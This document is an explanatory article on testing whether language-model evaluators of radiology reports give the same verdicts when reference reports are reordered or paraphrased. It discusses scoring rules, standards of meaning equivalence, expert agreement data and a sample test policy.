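# Testing whether language-model evaluators keep their verdicts when the reference text is reordered or paraphrased

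## How a language model grades a text against a reference

A reference-based evaluator is a language model that grades one text, the candidate, by comparing it with another, the reference, which experts have written or approved. The evaluator returns a verdict, which can be a label, a score, a list of errors or a ranking. Researchers also call such evaluators LLM judges, and use them because expert grading is slow and costly.

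Every reference is one of many texts that its author could have written. A radiologist describing a chest X-ray may mention the heart before or after the lungs. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *RadSEM* that one radiologist may put several observations into a single sentence while another spreads them over several short ones. If these choices change the verdict on a candidate even though the patient's chest is the same, part of the score reflects the habits of whoever wrote the reference. Testers can check for this by reordering the reference's sentences or by paraphrasing them in words meant to keep the same meaning. Most of the direct evidence comes from radiology, where a single "no" can reverse a finding.

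### The parts of an evaluator

An evaluator that grades against a reference needs an instruction, the reference, a candidate text and a rule for turning the model's output into a verdict. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists the reference as an input that only some LLM judges receive.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) graded answers to questions by giving a language model a short instruction. The model must judge whether a prediction matches a reference answer. It must ignore any explanation around the final answer and must not answer the question itself. The question, the reference and the prediction follow the instruction. The model returns true or false with a brief reason, and accuracy is the share of answers marked true.

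Chest X-ray reports need a longer instruction. *FineRadScore* (Huang, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) uses one that defines four grades of clinical severity, with examples of each. The instruction also specifies that the difference between "no pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion is seen" is not an error, and then gives five worked examples. Ordinary code then converts the model's corrections into a number. Changing the instruction or the code creates a different evaluator, even when the underlying model stays the same.

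### Four forms of verdict

Suppose the reference reads: "Heart size is normal. There is a small left pleural effusion. There is a nodule in the right lung." A pleural effusion is fluid in the space around a lung, and a nodule is a small spot that may need follow-up. The candidate reads: "Heart size is normal. There is a small right pleural effusion." The candidate agrees with the reference about the heart, puts the fluid on the wrong side, and omits the nodule.

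In the simplest kind of verdict, the model reads both texts and returns an overall score, such as 0.4 out of 1. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) introduces VERT, an evaluator that asks the model for both an overall score and error counts. The model produces the score directly, so nobody can recompute it from the counts.

In *GREEN*, Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to sort errors into six categories: false findings, missing findings, wrong location, wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference doesn't make, and the omission of a comparison that it does make. The model also separates errors that could alter clinical decisions from those that could not. The score is the number of matched findings divided by the sum of matched findings and clinically significant errors. The example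 has one match (the heart) and two significant errors (location and omission), so it scores 1/3.

FineRadScore returns the fewest line-by-line corrections that would make the candidate's content match the reference. Here it should change "right" to "left" in the second line and insert a line about the nodule. It also grades the severity of each correction. Under its instructions, an effusion in the wrong place is an urgent error (3 points), and a nodule that needs follow-up is an actionable but nonurgent one (2 points). Huang and colleagues calculate a report score, where higher is worse, by either adding the grades (5 in this case) or taking the worst one (3).

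In RadSEM, the evaluator of Yang and colleagues, a language model splits both reports into atomic statements, short sentences that each make one claim and can stand alone. It then pairs the statements that agree, and it is not allowed to pair statements that contradict each other. Fluid on the left and fluid on the right could both be true of one patient, but they are different findings, so they should not be paired either. This leaves the three abnormal statements about fluid on the left, fluid on the right and the nodule unpaired. Fixed code gives abnormal findings 90% of the weight and normal ones 10%, so the reports score 0.1 for agreeing about the heart.

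The choice of form affects accuracy as well as legibility. Bologna and colleagues ran several evaluators on 444 reports that experts had scored, and used Kendall's tau to compare the evaluators' rankings with the experts'. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With GPT-4.1 mini, VERT reached 0.45, GREEN 0.42 and FineRadScore 0.14. The order changed on a second dataset with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where FineRadScore reached 0.38, VERT 0.34 and GREEN 0.32.

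### Why word overlap gave way to language models

Earlier measures counted shared words. BLEU computes the share of the candidate's word sequences that also occur in the reference and lowers the result if the candidate is shorter than the reference. BLEU-1 uses single words only. Huang and colleagues show it failing on the candidate "there is a focal lesion" and the reference "there is no focal lesion". Four of the candidate's five words occur in the reference and the lengths are equal, so BLEU-1 is 0.8 out of 1, even though the candidate reports an abnormality that the reference rules out.

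Word overlap can also score a correct answer too low. For questions about stories, Hua and colleagues computed word-level F1, which balances the share of the candidate's words found in the reference against the share of the reference's words found in the candidate. "Fifty years" scores 0.5 against "50 years", although the answer is right. The same measure, which drops articles before counting, would give the focal-lesion pair 0.89.

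In their experiment, seven models answered questions from six benchmarks under 12 differently worded prompts. The form of the answers varied with the prompt, and rigid scoring rules marked many correct answers wrong that a language model accepted. On the story questions, the average correlation between the model rankings under different prompts was 0.59 with word-level F1 and 0.87 with a language model as evaluator. Rules that score the likelihood of each answer option did no better than string matching. Under these rules, Gemma-2's accuracy on a multiple-choice science test ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard deviation was 0.005 when a language model graded the answers.

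On mathematics problems, where the rules included a check for equivalent expressions, the old method was about as stable as the new one, so its instability elsewhere came from rules that could not recognise equivalence. Agreement between the evaluator and human graders was lowest on the story questions, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.67, against 0.92 over all six benchmarks. The human graders agreed with one another hardly better on those questions, at 0.69, so free wording is hard for people as well. The experiment varied the wording of the candidates and kept the references unchanged.

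In radiology the gain is smaller than these figures might suggest. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RadEval*, had radiologists count errors in 624 candidate reports. Across all the reports, BLEU showed no reliable relation to the number of significant errors (Kendall's tau of 0.03), while GREEN showed a weak tendency to give higher scores to reports with fewer errors, as it should (−0.18). Among candidates for the same X-ray study, the two measures were nearly equal, at −0.15 for BLEU and −0.20 for GREEN. Bologna and colleagues nevertheless left word-overlap measures out of their comparison, citing those measures' weaker agreement with expert judgment.

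### Four things a test can alter

Many experiments go under the name of robustness tests for LLM judges, and they alter different inputs.

Some studies alter the instruction, as *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* did in 825 conditions across 12 datasets. *JudgeSense* (2026) reworded the instruction for 25 judges and found lower agreement almost everywhere than when it sent the identical prompt twice. Other studies swap the order of two competing answers, which matters only for evaluators that pick a winner. In an example from *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), the task is to find two rhymes for "Moon", and the answer "Soon, Loon" appears once as Response A and once as Response B.

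A test can also alter the graded response. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) paraphrased only that response. In their worst case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score to 40% of paraphrased student essays, though the sample was ten essays.

The reference sets the standard for every candidate, so its wording can shift the scores of all the systems under comparison and may favour the one whose style resembles it. Fewer experiments address the reference than the other inputs. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, altered all four inputs in separate checks, but changed the reference only by shortening it, removing it, replacing it with another question's reference or appending an irrelevant notice, and did not test a paraphrase.

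### When altering the candidate can stand in for altering the reference

Paraphrased candidates are more common in the literature than paraphrased references, so it would help if the candidates could stand in for the references. They can if the evaluator gives the same verdict when the two texts are swapped. The X-ray example shows which scoring rules meet this condition. The table covers GREEN, RadSEM and two other evaluators.

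*MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) introduces RadFact, which returns two numbers. Logical precision is the share of candidate sentences that follow from the reference, so it falls when the candidate adds something false. Logical recall is the share of reference sentences that follow from the candidate, so it falls when the candidate omits something.

CRIMSON (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) ignores normal findings and weights abnormal ones by urgency. It subtracts the weight of false findings from the credit for correct ones and divides the result by the total weight of the reference's findings. The figures below assume a weight of 0.5 for each effusion and for the nodule, and half credit for an effusion on the wrong side.

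| Score | Texts as given | Texts exchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GREEN | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| RadSEM | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| RadFact precision | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| RadFact recall | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| CRIMSON | 0.25 | −0.20 |

CRIMSON deliberately treats false findings and omissions differently. A score of 0 is equivalent to giving the radiologist a blank normal report. A candidate with more false findings than correct ones scores below 0 because someone has to remove the false ones, while omissions alone cannot lower the score below 0.

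Under a rule like this, the same paraphrasing error affects the score differently depending on whether it is in the candidate or the reference. Suppose both texts mention a nodule in the right lung, and a careless paraphrase changes this to a nodule in the right upper lobe. If the error is in the candidate, the reference does not support the added detail, and RadFact's precision drops. If it is in the reference, the candidate's vaguer sentence still follows from it, so precision stays the same and recall drops. A study that paraphrased candidates and reported precision would therefore reveal little about how paraphrasing the reference affects precision.

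A symmetric formula is not enough either, because a language model supplies the counts that go into it. Bologna and colleagues found that radiology evaluators tend to miscount errors such as omissions. Zhang's experiment shows how large the imbalance can get. Three models graded answers that contained only half of what the reference contained, and the correct label was "partially supported". When the instruction told them to split the candidate into claims and check each one, they gave that label to 55.5%, 16% and 12.5% of the half-answers. When it told them to split the reference instead, the figures were 95%, 87% and 74.5%. (Whether an evaluator ought to object to a half-answer is a separate question: grading a small sample by hand, Zhang accepted nine out of ten.)

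So a result for paraphrased candidates is indirect evidence about paraphrased references. The evidence is fairly good if the evaluator gives the same verdict when the two texts are swapped, and poor if it does not. This matters for FineRadScore in particular, because Huang and colleagues shuffled the reference but paraphrased the candidate.

### Invariance tests and sensitivity tests

Reordering or paraphrasing a reference is an invariance test, because the meaning stays the same and the verdict should too. A sensitivity test checks whether the verdict changes when the meaning does, for instance when "no nodule" becomes "a nodule". Dev and colleagues include both kinds in their software, calling them consistency tests and discriminative tests, respectively.

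An invariance test cannot show on its own that an evaluator works. If an evaluator answers "correct" whatever it receives, then paraphrasing the references for 100 candidates, shuffling their sentences or repeating the whole run will not change any of its verdicts. Only reversing the main finding in each reference reveals the problem, because every candidate that was right becomes wrong and the evaluator still answers "correct".

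Real evaluators can come close to this. When GPT-4.1 checked the candidate claim by claim in Zhang's experiment, it accepted nearly all the complete answers but failed to flag about five in six of the incomplete ones. An evaluator that seldom objects has few objections to withdraw when someone rewords the reference, so its verdicts will look steady. Exact string comparison fails the opposite way. It scores perfectly on sensitivity because it reacts to every reversed finding, but it also rejects every paraphrase.

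## Deciding which differences in meaning should change the verdict

An invariance test needs pairs of references that mean the same thing, and a sensitivity test needs pairs that differ in something important. Testers therefore have to decide what counts as the same before they run either test, and a careless decision can reverse the result. Suppose a tester paraphrases 100 references and accidentally changes the clinical content of eight. An evaluator that reads them all correctly may change eight verdicts and look less reliable than one that misses the changes and keeps all 100.

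Testers can choose among three standards of sameness: strict synonymy, mutual entailment and equivalence for a purpose.

### Strict synonymy

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in "On Likeness of Meaning" (1949) that no two words have exactly the same meaning, only more or less similar ones. "Unicorn" and "centaur" apply to the same things, since neither applies to anything, but they differ in meaning. Goodman explained this difference through longer phrases that contain the words. "Unicorn-picture" and "centaur-picture", for example, apply to different pictures. He therefore required synonyms to apply to the same things both on their own and in all such compounds. Even "doctor" and "physician" fail this test, because the phrase "a doctor who is not a physician" is a doctor-description but not a physician-description, even though no such doctor could exist.

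W. V. Quine's "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) raises a different doubt, about whether synonymy is clear enough to use. A natural definition is that synonyms can replace each other in any sentence without making a true sentence false. But "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" differ in meaning and apply to the same animals, so exchanging them keeps ordinary factual sentences true. The exchange can make a true sentence false only when the sentence contains a word like "necessarily". For example, every creature with a heart necessarily has a heart, but does not necessarily have kidneys. Quine objected that "necessarily" here means "true because of what the words mean", so the definition relies on the notion it should explain. He did accept one kind of synonym, an abbreviation that someone introduces by stating what it stands for.

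Radiology reports use many abbreviations, such as "ET tube" for endotracheal tube. A test that only swapped abbreviations for their full forms would cover very little of the variation in how radiologists word reports, so testers need a weaker standard than identical meaning.

### Mutual entailment

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two texts entail each other if they are true in exactly the same situations. "New left retrocardiac opacity" and "New opacity behind the heart on the left side" entail each other because "retrocardiac" means behind the heart. The difference between technical and plain wording doesn't affect entailment.

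Researchers who build language software usually relax the word "must". For the first Recognising Textual Entailment challenge, a competition held in 2005, Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini counted one text as entailing another if a person reading the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true. "No pleural effusion is seen" shows why this matters. Strictly, the sentence leaves room for an effusion too small to see, but a typical reader takes it to mean that there is none. The relaxed version suits radiology better, provided that testers write down the background knowledge they assume. (It has a price: several "most likely" steps in a row can add up to an unlikely one, so testers should compare every paraphrase with the original and never with an earlier paraphrase.)

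To compare whole reports, a tester can check whether each statement in one report follows from the other report, and vice versa, as RadFact does. Both directions are necessary because a paraphrase that drops a sentence still follows from the original. Yang and colleagues treat pairs in which only one statement follows from the other as an intermediate case. RadSEM can match a broad statement with a more specific one, but gives only partial credit when abnormal detail is missing.

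Mutual entailment ignores how much a difference in meaning matters. A breathing tube "within 0.9 cm of the carina" (the point where the windpipe divides) is also within 1 cm of it, but the reverse does not follow, so the pair fails over a millimetre of tube position. A pair in which a 3-cm mass becomes an 8-cm mass also fails, although that change could alter cancer treatment.

### Equivalence for a purpose

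Two texts are equivalent for a purpose if a competent reader with that purpose would make the same decision after reading either. Radiologists' definitions of error often have this form. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) defined a clinically significant error as one that may affect patient care or that the radiologist would need to communicate to the clinician. They defined an insignificant error as one that does not change the patient's management but still needs correcting, and they told reviewers to disregard style. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls a difference major when it would change management.

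Readers apply the same idea without a formal definition. In *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025), one reader of breast-imaging reports judged the difference between categories 4A and 4 not clinically relevant "in this case". Category 4 means suspicious and 4A is its low-suspicion subdivision, so 4A entails 4 but not the reverse. Doctors normally recommend a biopsy for both.

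To apply this standard, a tester needs to know the reason for the scan and the patient's age, which the text may not contain. When a scan is for suspected pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung's arteries), Corbière and colleagues treat a report's failure to say "no pulmonary embolism" as critical. They treat the omission of a negative statement as routine if the statement answers no clinical question. Baharoon and colleagues consider calcification of the aorta expected in a 75-year-old, but say it may call for action in a 25-year-old.

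It also matters whether "would take the same decision" describes what readers do or what they ought to do. In "On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies" (1982), Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, students and physicians to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Respondents chose surgery more often when the figures gave the chance of living than when they gave the chance of dying. Texts that entail each other, such as "90% survive" and "10% die", can therefore lead real readers to different decisions. For grading, it is better to use what readers ought to do, because otherwise the evaluator would have to imitate their mistakes.

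### Where the standards part

The table shows how five pairs fare under all three standards. None can be confidently accepted under strict synonymy, and the other two standards give different results for the middle three pairs.

| Pair | Strict synonymy | Mutual entailment | Same decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "New left retrocardiac opacity" / "New opacity behind the heart on the left side" | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
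| "ET tube within 0.9 cm of the carina" / "ET tube within 1 cm of the carina" | No | No, only left to right | Yes |
| "80% stenosis" / "Severe stenosis" | No | No, only left to right | Usually |
| "An infiltrate is likely present" / "A possible infiltrate is suggested" | No | No, at most left to right | Disputed |
| "Pulmonary edema has improved" / "Pulmonary edema has worsened" | No | No, in neither direction | No |

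Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A multicenter benchmark and clinically structured metric for coronary CTA report generation*, replaced half of the words of degree in coronary CT reports with percentages. They regarded "severe stenosis" and "80% stenosis" as clinically equivalent descriptions of a narrowed heart artery, so a good metric's score should not drop. But CAD-RADS 2.0, the usual reporting scheme for these scans, puts severe stenosis at 70–99%, according to *Coronary computed tomography angiography for clinical practice*. A severe stenosis could therefore be 72% or 95%, so replacing "severe" with "80%" adds a fact that the radiologist never stated.

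For a doctor choosing the next test, the added fact may be harmless. *Comparative evaluation of large language models for generating CAD-RADS 2.0-compliant diagnostic conclusions* (2026) gives the same options for any narrowing of 70–99% in one or two vessels, either invasive angiography, which images the arteries through a catheter, or a test of how well the heart's blood supply functions. A complete blockage has its own category, in which invasive angiography is mandatory. The severity scale of Ye and colleagues stops at "severe", and their data summary groups severe narrowing with blockage. Changing "severe stenosis" to "occlusion" would probably make no difference on that scale, although it changes the guideline's next step.

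Other readers, such as a cardiologist comparing this report with next year's, may want to know whether a narrowing went from 72% to 95%, a change that is lost if both reports say "severe". Even so, *Coronary Computer Tomography Angiography in 2021* generally recommends reporting a range instead of an exact percentage, because most CT scanners resolve only half as much detail as invasive angiography. "80%" can therefore suggest more precision than the scan supports.

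Whether a number entails a category also depends on the cut-offs used. *Current Advancements in the Diagnosis and Management of Mild-to-moderate Coronary Stenosis* lists three sets. A narrowing of 80% is severe in all three, while a narrowing of 27% is mild in two and minimal in the other. A tester who replaces words with numbers therefore has to specify which set applies.

*ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a dataset that classes the change from "A possible infiltrate is suggested" to "An infiltrate is likely present" as insignificant. An infiltrate is a hazy area in the lung that may indicate pneumonia. "Likely" expresses more certainty than "possible", and whether the difference matters depends on how sure a doctor wants to be before acting. Suppose readers take "possible" to mean a 30% chance and "likely" a 70% chance. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics above 20% would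 treat the patient in both cases, and one who waits for 80% would treat in neither. A doctor with a 50% threshold would treat the patient only if the report used "likely".

Clinicians have not agreed on when a change in certainty should alter the verdict. Li and colleagues count the change from "may represent atelectasis or pneumonia" to "represents atelectasis" as significant, because a doctor might then withhold antibiotics. (Atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung.) Corbière and colleagues are stricter about critical findings. If the reference states one, any hedge in the candidate makes the match incorrect. This question comes up often because language models can change how certain a statement is when they paraphrase it.

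### Differences that clinicians have already sorted

For each of twelve aspects of a report, Li and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrite chest X-ray reports so that only that aspect changed, sometimes in a way that mattered clinically and sometimes not. Clinicians checked the resulting 400 pairs, half of which differed in a clinically significant way. The table gives slightly shortened versions of the published examples for six aspects. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall.

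| Aspect | Significant change | Insignificant change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location | Left-sided rib fractures → right rib fractures | Left retrocardiac opacity → opacity behind the heart on the left |
| Size or distance | 3-cm mass → 8-cm mass | Tube within 1 cm of the carina → within 0.9 cm |
| Negation | No evidence of pneumothorax → pneumothorax is present | No pleural effusion is seen → no definite pleural effusion |
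| Comparison | Edema has improved → edema has worsened | No interval change in effusion → effusion essentially unchanged |
| Uncertainty | Pneumonia is indeterminate → pneumonia exists | Possible infiltrate → infiltrate likely present |
| Style | Effusions larger on the left → fluid greater on the right | The same findings in another order |

Most of the significant changes contradict the original. The exception is uncertainty, where "pneumonia exists" claims more than the original without contradicting it. The style example belongs under location, because the rewrite not only uses plainer words but also moves the larger effusion to the other side. Sorting pairs by the kind of edit would have put this example with the harmless rewordings, so it is safer to sort by the difference in content.

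Only some of the insignificant changes pass mutual entailment. The location pair and the reordered list do, but "no definite pleural effusion" is a weaker claim than "no pleural effusion is seen", and 0.9 cm is a slightly different measurement. In the other aspects, Li and colleagues also accept "severe" becoming "moderate-to-severe", and "mass" becoming the broader term "lesion". But they treat some losses of precision as significant, such as changing "a cavitary lesion, suggesting tuberculosis" to "a hole, suggesting infection". Describing a 3-cm mass as "very large" is also significant, because a reader may take that to mean 5 cm or more and assign a higher cancer stage. This change replaces a number with words, and Ye and colleagues treated the reverse substitution as harmless.

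Some of the changes judged insignificant add or remove a fact. One drops "right" from a description of a blunted costophrenic angle (the corner between the diaphragm and the ribs), because clinicians can see the side on the image. Another adds a normal heart-size measurement to a report about rib fractures. Both judgments are reasonable for a doctor who has the image and is thinking about treatment, but an evaluator that reads only text cannot look up the missing side. Testers who borrow these pairs for an invariance test should remove the ones that add or drop facts, because those test whether an evaluator ignores unimportant content rather than whether it recognises the same content in other words.

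### How far experts agree

The most widely used expert judgments of this kind are in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset* (Yu, Endo and colleagues, 2023). Six radiologists compared candidate reports with the reference for 50 chest X-ray studies, with four candidates per study, for a total of 200 pairs. The candidates were existing reports, chosen from a large collection because each scored highest against the reference on one of four automatic measures. The radiologists counted significant and insignificant errors separately in six categories, which GREEN later adopted, so each radiologist entered twelve numbers per candidate.

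The dataset contains the counts but not the radiologists' reasons. As Li and colleagues point out, it also has no separate category for size, uncertainty or internal contradictions, so a radiologist who noticed that "possible" had become "likely" had no obvious place to record it. A similar dataset, *Radiology Report Generation Models Evaluation Dataset For Chest X-rays (RadEvalX)*, uses eight categories but only two radiologists.

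To measure how closely the six radiologists' counts agreed, Li and colleagues calculated the correlation between every two radiologists (1 for counts that rise and fall together perfectly, about 0 for unrelated counts). They averaged these correlations separately for each category and each of the four sets of candidates. The averages ranged from 0.12 to 0.55 for significant errors and from −0.06 to 0.32 for insignificant ones. The table shows these figures averaged over the four sets.

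| Error category | Significant errors | Insignificant errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False finding | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Missing finding | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Wrong location | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Wrong severity | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Comparison that the reference does not make | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| Missing comparison | 0.28 | 0.15 |

The radiologists agreed most about findings that were present in one report and absent from the other. They agreed less about the details of a finding, which a paraphrase is likely to change.

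The correlations probably make the disagreement look worse than it was. When errors are rare, one difference of opinion can eliminate the correlation. If two radiologists each find a single insignificant error in 50 reports, but in different reports, they agree about 48 of the 50, yet their correlation is −0.02. Yu and colleagues also chose high-scoring candidates, which were fairly accurate, so there was less variation for the radiologists to agree on.

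Other studies show that agreement depends on what experts are asked to judge. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, two senior radiologists only had to decide whether a report contained an error, and kappa was 0.78 at one centre and 0.85 at the other. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists graded the risk posed by generated reports, and kappa was 0.30, or 0.45 with partial credit for neighbouring grades. The tasks and reports differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results fit the idea that experts agree more easily on whether something is wrong than on how much it matters.

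The people who design a test are not reliable judges of importance either. For a benchmark of CT reports, Corbière and colleagues had a language model insert errors that were all intended to be clinically significant. Radiologists who didn't know where the errors were logged 1,582 errors and rated only 29% of them significant. Some of the logged errors may not have been among the planned ones, so 29% is not the success rate of the insertions, but the result does show that a designer's intention cannot determine which errors count as significant.

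Asking experts about one isolated change ("would the next step differ?") is simpler than asking them to count errors over a whole report, where two radiologists may see the same problem and count it as one error or as two. Several experts should answer independently, and the main result should use only the pairs on which nearly all of them agree. If six experts split evenly, neither verdict is wrong, and counting a changed verdict as a failure would only reward the evaluator for matching half of the panel. These pairs are still worth keeping because they show how the evaluator behaves in cases where a clinic may need a human decision.

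### For and against a standard tied to a purpose

The main argument for treating two references as equivalent when they lead the reader to the same decision is that people use reports to make decisions. Under mutual entailment, a reference changes meaning if the reported position of a tube shifts by a millimetre, which an evaluator that counts significant errors should ignore. Mutual entailment also gives every difference equal weight, whereas judging by the reader's decision lets testers concentrate on differences that could harm a patient. Clinical guidelines often specify the next step for each category of finding, so the experts need not rely on intuition alone.

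However, different readers use the same report. An emergency doctor may only need to know that a mass is present, while a surgeon needs its size and a radiologist reading next year's scan needs the old measurement. A patient may know "breathing tube" but not "endotracheal tube". "Breathing tube" could mislead a specialist, though, because it might also mean a tracheostomy tube, which enters through the neck. Sharma and colleagues report that tube as a separate device. If a tester asks only what the emergency doctor would do, a paraphrase can pass even though it removes the size that the surgeon needs.

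Testers can list the reports' readers and count a difference as meaningful if it would change any listed reader's decision. A longer list makes the standard stricter. If the list included every possible reader and decision, almost any difference in what two texts claim would matter to someone, and the standard would be close to mutual entailment, which requires each text to imply the other. Testers who don't know who will read the reports should therefore start from mutual entailment and allow exceptions only for purposes they can name.

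Small changes that are each within tolerance can add up to a large one, which is another reason to compare every altered reference with the original. For lung nodules of 6 mm or more, Baharoon and colleagues count a measurement error as significant only if it exceeds 4 mm. Changing 8 mm to 12 mm or 12 mm to 16 mm is therefore negligible, but changing 8 mm to 16 mm is significant. A permitted change can also cross a threshold for clinical decisions. For nodules under 6 mm the permitted difference is 2 mm, so 5 mm may become 7 mm. That crosses the 6 mm threshold at which the 2017 guideline of the Fleischner Society, a group of chest-imaging specialists, generally starts routine follow-up of solid nodules.

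The dependence on context is harder to remove, because the data may not include the reason for the scan, and guidelines change. Yang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by scoring only the Findings section, which describes the image. They leave out the Impression, the summary diagnosis, because it may draw on the patient's history and other information that the image doesn't show. Testers who include Impressions have to give that context to the experts who sort the pairs.

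On balance, mutual entailment is the better test of whether a paraphrase has kept the meaning. A policy can also use the reader's decision, which is the better test of whether a lost or added detail should affect the verdict.

### A written policy for ten differences

Suppose a hospital wants to test an evaluator that counts clinically significant errors in draft chest X-ray and coronary CT reports. The hospital's policy names two readers, the doctor who chooses the next test or treatment and the radiologist who will compare the next scan with this report. The hospital adopts CAD-RADS 2.0 for degrees of stenosis. Six clinicians see each pair, along with the patient's age and the reason for the scan, and vote independently.

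The verdict must not change if each text follows from the other, or if all six clinicians agree that neither reader would act differently. It must change if at least five of the six agree that one of the readers would act differently. All other pairs are disputed. Another hospital could choose a cut-off other than five. The classes below show how the clinicians might plausibly vote.

| Original reference → altered reference | The verdict | Reason |
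| --- | --- | --- |
| "Heart size is normal. No pneumothorax." → the same sentences in reverse order | Must not change | Each version follows from the other |
| "New left retrocardiac opacity" → "New opacity behind the heart on the left side" | Must not change | Plain words for a technical term |
| "ET tube within 1 cm of the carina" → "within 0.9 cm" | Must not change | A millimetre alters neither reader's action |
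| "Left-sided rib fractures" → "right rib fractures" | Must change | Wrong side |
| "No evidence of pneumothorax" → "Pneumothorax is present" | Must change | Could lead to an unnecessary chest tube |
| "3-cm mass" → "8-cm mass" | Must change | Could alter cancer stage and treatment |
| "Pulmonary edema has improved" → "has worsened" | Must change | Could lead to stronger medication |
| "80% stenosis" → "severe stenosis" | Disputed, reported separately | Same next test, but the later comparison loses a figure |
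| "A possible infiltrate is suggested" → "An infiltrate is likely present" | Disputed, reported separately | Depends on the doctor's threshold for treatment |
| "No pleural effusion is seen" → "There is no definite pleural effusion" | Disputed, reported separately | Some readers take "definite" as a hedge |

"Must change" holds only for some candidates, so the policy has to specify which. In every row of the table, the candidate agrees with the original reference. A candidate that didn't mention the rib fractures at all would miss one finding whichever side the reference named, so the error count should stay the same. Some alterations also matter only in the candidate or only in the reference. When the scan is meant to rule out an embolism, a candidate that omits "no pulmonary embolism" makes a critical error. If the sentence is removed from the reference instead, a candidate that still contains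 it makes no error under the rules of Corbière and colleagues, who penalise an unsupported statement only when it asserts an abnormality.

The policy should also depend on the form of the verdict. An evaluator that lists every discrepancy may reasonably mention the tube's 0.9 cm, as long as it does not count the difference as a significant error. In that case, "must not change" should apply only to the significant errors on the list.

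The hospital should date the policy and store the clinicians' votes before anyone runs the evaluator. Otherwise testers may be tempted to move a pair into the disputed group after seeing the evaluator get it wrong. If a pair turns out to be in the wrong class, the testers can correct it and publish the results under both the original and corrected classifications.

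## Reordering the reference without changing what it says

Many findings in a chest X-ray report can be reordered without changing their meaning. For example, "Heart size is normal. No pneumothorax." means the same in either order because each sentence makes a complete claim on its own. Other sentences depend on what comes before them, and a program that shuffles sentences without checking for this will change their meaning.

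### When order carries meaning

Reordering can separate a pronoun from what it refers to. The "it" in "It has grown" depends on an earlier sentence, as do phrases such as "this lesion" and "no other fracture". Replacing the pronouns doesn't always solve the problem. In *Automatic Evaluation of Information Ordering*, Lapata (2006) shuffled eight-sentence news and accident reports to study how people react to disordered text. Lapata replaced pronouns with what they referred to and left out texts containing connectives such as "but". In one text, a sentence about weekly seizures of "hundreds of kilograms" originally follows a sentence about all the hashish entering Europe through southern Spain. After shuffling, it follows a sentence about a single gang, so a reader could think that the gang loses that much every week. This wasn't a problem for Lapata's experiment, which needed disordered texts,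 but it would be for an invariance test, which needs the meaning to stay the same.

Connectives such as "therefore" tie a sentence to the one before it. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) holds that someone who says "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave" says that the man is English and that he is brave, but only implies that his bravery follows from his being English. The implied part may be what matters to a doctor. "The tip of the breathing tube is in the right main bronchus. The left lung has therefore collapsed" suggests that pulling the tube back should help. If reordering puts a sentence about an old rib fracture between these two, the fracture seems to have caused the collapse.

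The order of events is harder to handle. Grice listed "Be orderly" among the rules that speakers normally follow, and Wilson and Sperber (1998), in *Pragmatics and time*, explain it as an instruction to recount events in the order they happened. "Peter left and Mary got angry" therefore suggests a different story from "Mary got angry and Peter left". Grice treated the sequence as an implication, but Wilson and Sperber argue that it is part of the claim itself, because a listener can reject the first version by replying, "No. Mary got angry and Peter left." Whether the two versions are equivalent under strict entailment depends on who is right. Either way, they differ under the relaxed standard, which relies on what a typical reader would infer.

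Sentences don't always follow the order of events, though. In "The glass broke. John dropped it", a reader assumes that the drop came first, because it explains the breakage. *Temporal interpretation, discourse relations and commonsense entailment* (Lascarides and Asher, 1993) accounts for such readings with rules that hold unless overridden and that draw on knowledge of causes as well as of language. A tester therefore can't tell from grammar alone which sentences can be reordered without changing the meaning. "The team removed the chest tube. The patient became breathless" suggests that removing the tube caused the problem. Reversing the sentences suggests that the patient was breathless before the tube was removed.

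Instructions allow even less reordering, since reversing "Flush the line. Inject the contrast agent" produces a different procedure. A heading has to move with its text, because "No abnormality" makes a different claim under "Left kidney" than under "Liver". In *Decontextualization*, Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) asked annotators to rewrite Wikipedia sentences so that they made sense alone, and found that the annotators often needed the section headings to do it.

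A radiologist may also list findings by urgency, such as an aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) before a harmless kidney cyst. Swapping them keeps both findings but loses the ranking. If the text states that the list is in order of urgency, the swap makes that statement false. If the ranking is only a habit of the department, the clinicians who write the test policy have to decide whether the order is part of the report's meaning.

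### The procedure

The tester first chooses whether to move sentences, findings (which may take several sentences each) or whole sections. Software that splits a report into sentences needs checking. For example, the rule Huang and colleagues used for candidate reports ignores any full stop directly after a digit, so it keeps "2.2 cm" together but fails to split after a sentence that ends in a year.

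Next, the tester marks dependencies by checking whether a reader would understand each sentence the same way if they saw it alone. If not, the tester notes which earlier sentence or heading the sentence depends on.

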